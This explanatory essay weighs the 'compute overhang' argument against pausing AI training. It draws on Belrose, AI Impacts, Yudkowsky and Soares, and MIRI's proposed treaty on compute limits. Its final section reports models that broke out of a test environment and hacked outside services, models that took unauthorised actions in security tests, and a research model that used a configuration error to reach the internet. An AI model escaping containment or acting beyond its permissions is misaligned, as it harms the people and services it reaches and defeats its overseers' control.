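In February 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that if AGI came sooner, the takeoff would probably be slower "due to less of a compute overhang". He thought a slower takeoff would give people more time to learn how to make AI safe. On this reasoning, a company that wants gradual progress should build AGI early, before chips become plentiful.

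Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, developed the argument that September in *AI pause will likely backfire*. Most proposals for a pause leave out chip research because the same chips have many other uses. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy in graphics chips doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty, and developers could use all of the gain as soon as a ban ended. Belrose thinks lifting the ban gradually would only partly help, since the legal limit would still have to rise faster than hardware would have improved without a pause. She also expects a real pause to end abruptly, because countries outside it would be catching up. Safety researchers would have spent the pause studying old models, so they would face an unusually large jump in capability with little relevant experience.

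### How large would the step be?

If the compute a developer can afford for one training run grows fourfold a year, the first run after a two-year pause could be 16 times as large as the last run before it. The jump would be smaller if the pause also slowed spending on hardware.

| What happens during the halt | Growth per year | Step after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Affordable compute grows as before | 4 times | 16 times |
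| It grows half as fast | 2 times | 4 times |
| Budgets stay flat while chips get cheaper at the recent rate | 1.49 times | 2.2 times |
| Budgets stay flat while chips get cheaper at Belrose's rate | 1.32 times | 1.7 times |

Cheaper chips alone therefore produce a modest step unless the pause lasts many years. The 16-fold step in two years would require companies to keep expanding their data centres for models they weren't allowed to train.

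AI Impacts doubts that chips would keep improving as quickly during a pause. AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips and the only market for Google's own AI chips, so a ban on progress would leave chip makers with fewer customers and less reason to improve their products. But a ban on training would still let people use existing models, which already takes a large share of OpenAI's compute, so demand for chips would probably grow more slowly rather than collapse.

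Developers would also need time to use the extra hardware. If they could enlarge their training runs only eightfold a year after a two-year halt, they would take four years to catch up with the old trend of fourfold growth a year. In 2020, companies had a surplus of money much like the surplus Belrose fears, but they still took more than three years to increase training compute a hundredfold.

A cautious developer could even train the models it had skipped. Suppose the 16-fold run would occupy its chips for 100 days. Runs of two, four and eight times the old size would take 12.5, 25 and 50 days on the same chips, so the developer could finish all three in about three months. Competition might make it unwilling to wait that long.

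The step could also be larger than 16-fold if researchers kept finding better methods during the pause. If efficiency tripled each year, two years of research would turn the 16-fold step into a 144-fold one. A ban on research would prevent this, but *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* finds that if AGI is close, holding back software while hardware accumulates can make the fastest possible takeoff much faster, because developers can run more AI researchers when it begins.

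### The search for other examples

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), AI Impacts looked for similar cases, in which an outside event had interrupted a technology's steady progress and better components had then allowed it to catch up. It summarised its answer as "No" after examining several hundred graphs from a database with 135 entries and from its own 21 case studies.

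The land speed record came closest. Progress stopped in 1939 and did not properly resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. Once record-breakers put jets in cars, the record rose very fast for two years, then stalled again without quite reaching the old trend. Few people put much money into the record, and AI Impacts suggests that somebody might have built a jet car earlier if the record had mattered more.

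Fibre-optic cables caught up with their old trend after a pause, but the pause was technical. Engineers had to make three changes at once before the next generation of cable would work. Prohibition in the United States was a more direct test, because the government banned alcohol in 1920 and lifted the ban in 1933. AI Impacts couldn't find good data on costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

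People expect little such catching up in other fields, such as nuclear power. Its supporters think looser regulation could cut construction costs tenfold, back to the level of the 1960s. If costs had kept falling at the 1960s rate, they would now be about a million times lower, and nobody expects a change in the rules to achieve that. Participants in a forum discussion of the search also considered navies between the world wars. The American navy may have followed a roughly similar pattern of catching up, but the other great powers' navies did not, and the size of a navy depends mostly on international tensions.

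AI Impacts suggests that overhangs are rare partly because governments seldom lift bans completely. American scientists, for example, suspended recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and replaced the suspension a year later with rules stricter than before. Investors and students also move to other fields during a long ban. AI Impacts therefore thinks AI progress would more likely resume at the old rate or a slower one.

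The search is only moderate evidence, because very few of the technologies had been stopped from outside and then fully released. One reader pointed out that progress in many technologies depends on research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. A commenter on Belrose's essay agreed that pausing AI and then lifting every limit would speed up takeoff, but disputed that anyone was proposing this.

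### Are smaller steps safer?

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares reject the overhang argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think intelligence probably has thresholds, so an AI that needs a large part of the world's computers might discover better algorithms and chip designs, which could soon make it possible to run a thousand faster AIs. Even without such discoveries, its developer could run many copies of it on the training hardware. Using every available chip would therefore not guarantee a gradual takeoff.

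They also doubt that people learn what they need to know from frequent releases. They think that nobody is close to understanding how to make an AI care about what its designers want, and that building more AIs as early as possible doesn't solve that problem.

Using the invented numbers above, suppose AI becomes dangerous at ten times today's training compute. Without a pause, developers reach that level in about 20 months and may train several weaker models on the way. With a two-year pause, they reach it in one step as soon as the pause ends. The pause delays the dangerous model by about four months, but developers skip the weaker ones. If people would have learned from the weaker models how to control the dangerous one, the pause does more harm than good. If they would have learned nothing useful, the delay is a small gain.

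If the danger instead lies at a thousand times today's compute, developers will reach it in about five years with or without the pause, provided they catch up completely. So the more certain someone is that developers will catch up, the less delay they should expect from a temporary pause. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt that lasts until the safety problem is solved, which avoids this difficulty for as long as governments can enforce it.

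They add that Altman undermined his argument by rushing to build far more computing hardware. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* made the same complaint, and its writer later noted that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. These purchases are hard to reconcile with Altman's 2023 argument because more chips would let a company run more copies of an AGI on the day it finished one. Altman could reply that chips in constant use are not an overhang for training, but they could still be used to run those copies.

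### Limits on hardware

If general intelligence requires a huge run of a known method, as the first view holds, a limit on compute can work because inspectors can look for the data centres. If Byrnes is right that a gaming card might be enough, the limit fails because millions of people already own suitable hardware. On the third view, a limit works at first, but steady gains in efficiency weaken it. The overhang argument also gets much of its support from the third view, since a pause would break the usual link between spending and progress.

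In November 2025, MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a detailed proposal for a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A halt by only those two countries might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

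The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Developers could add no more than 10^23 FLOP of training to existing models. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that inspectors could monitor.

These limits are far below what developers already use. The ban would rule out repeating the training run for DeepSeek's V3, and Grok 4 used about 500 times the permitted maximum. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody can predict how much compute would produce a dangerous system, and they wanted a margin for better algorithms. They calculate that 16 H100s, at half their peak speed in an 8-bit format, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore complete a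 small run, but a banned one would be impractically slow.

A limit on clusters below 16 chips would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. The 16-chip limit is already ambitious, though it would affect very few hobbyists.

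Better methods would soon make these limits ineffective if research continued. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a result that now takes 10^24 FLOP would take 10^22 in just over four years. The largest unmonitored cluster could do that much computation in about a week. The agreement would therefore also restrict research into more capable general AI. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but they admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea.

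Byrnes's scenario shows how much the agreement depends on its research ban. His ten H100s fall below the cluster limit. A run of 2 × 10^22 FLOP would legally need approval, but no inspector would be monitoring the chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that methods other than deep learning would probably need much less compute, and that the agreement would fail if those methods succeeded.

The proposal would let factories keep making AI chips as long as inspectors tracked each one to a monitored facility, and owners could keep running existing models. This would preserve the benefits of current AI, but it would also let an overhang build up, so a country that broke the agreement might be able to train a dangerous system quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more if the coalition instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them. They chose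 the more permissive version as a compromise, and concede that there is not yet the political will for either version.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, while smaller runs continued. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Research continued, and the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in mid-August, according to Fortune (2026).

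Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused some training after its models took unauthorised actions during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks on unreleased models for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed most of this training, but some tasks stayed on hold until staff could review them or install better monitoring.

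OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its leading models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By then it had blocked internet access and fixed flaws that its own AI agents had found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that the company expects to need more pauses.

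The latest pause is closer to the kind that worries Belrose, because it delays the initial training of a new flagship model. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone this training by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that smaller research projects are continuing. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in a stock-market listing less than two weeks earlier, so the delay seems unlikely to reduce its chip purchases much.

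No clear jump has followed any of the completed pauses. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap", according to Axios. But OpenAI had already been testing Astra in early August, and the large run it restarted was for later versions. Astra also didn't lead on every measure. Artificial Analysis, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, initially scored it level with OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had improved on GPT-6 Astra, but only about as much as new versions ordinarily do. In early December, OpenAI was still offering GPT-6 models.

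These pauses were too short to test the overhang argument well. The table shows how much growth would normally occur over the same periods, assuming training compute grows fivefold a year and the record score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rises 14 points a year.

| Length of pause | Growth in training compute | Rise in the index |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days (OpenAI, September) | 5% | 0.4 points |
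| Two weeks (OpenAI, summer) | 6% | 0.5 points |
| Six weeks (Anthropic, planned) | 20% | 1.6 points |
| Two years (hypothetical) | 25-fold | 28 points |

Even if a developer made up all the lost growth at once, the gain would be half a point, which nobody could detect when the uncertainty in one model's score can span seven points. The companies also kept running experiments and moved staff to security work, so a better or worse model afterwards could have several causes. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its current delay if security hasn't improved enough by January. A year-long delay would be a much better test, since compute would normally grow fivefold in that time.
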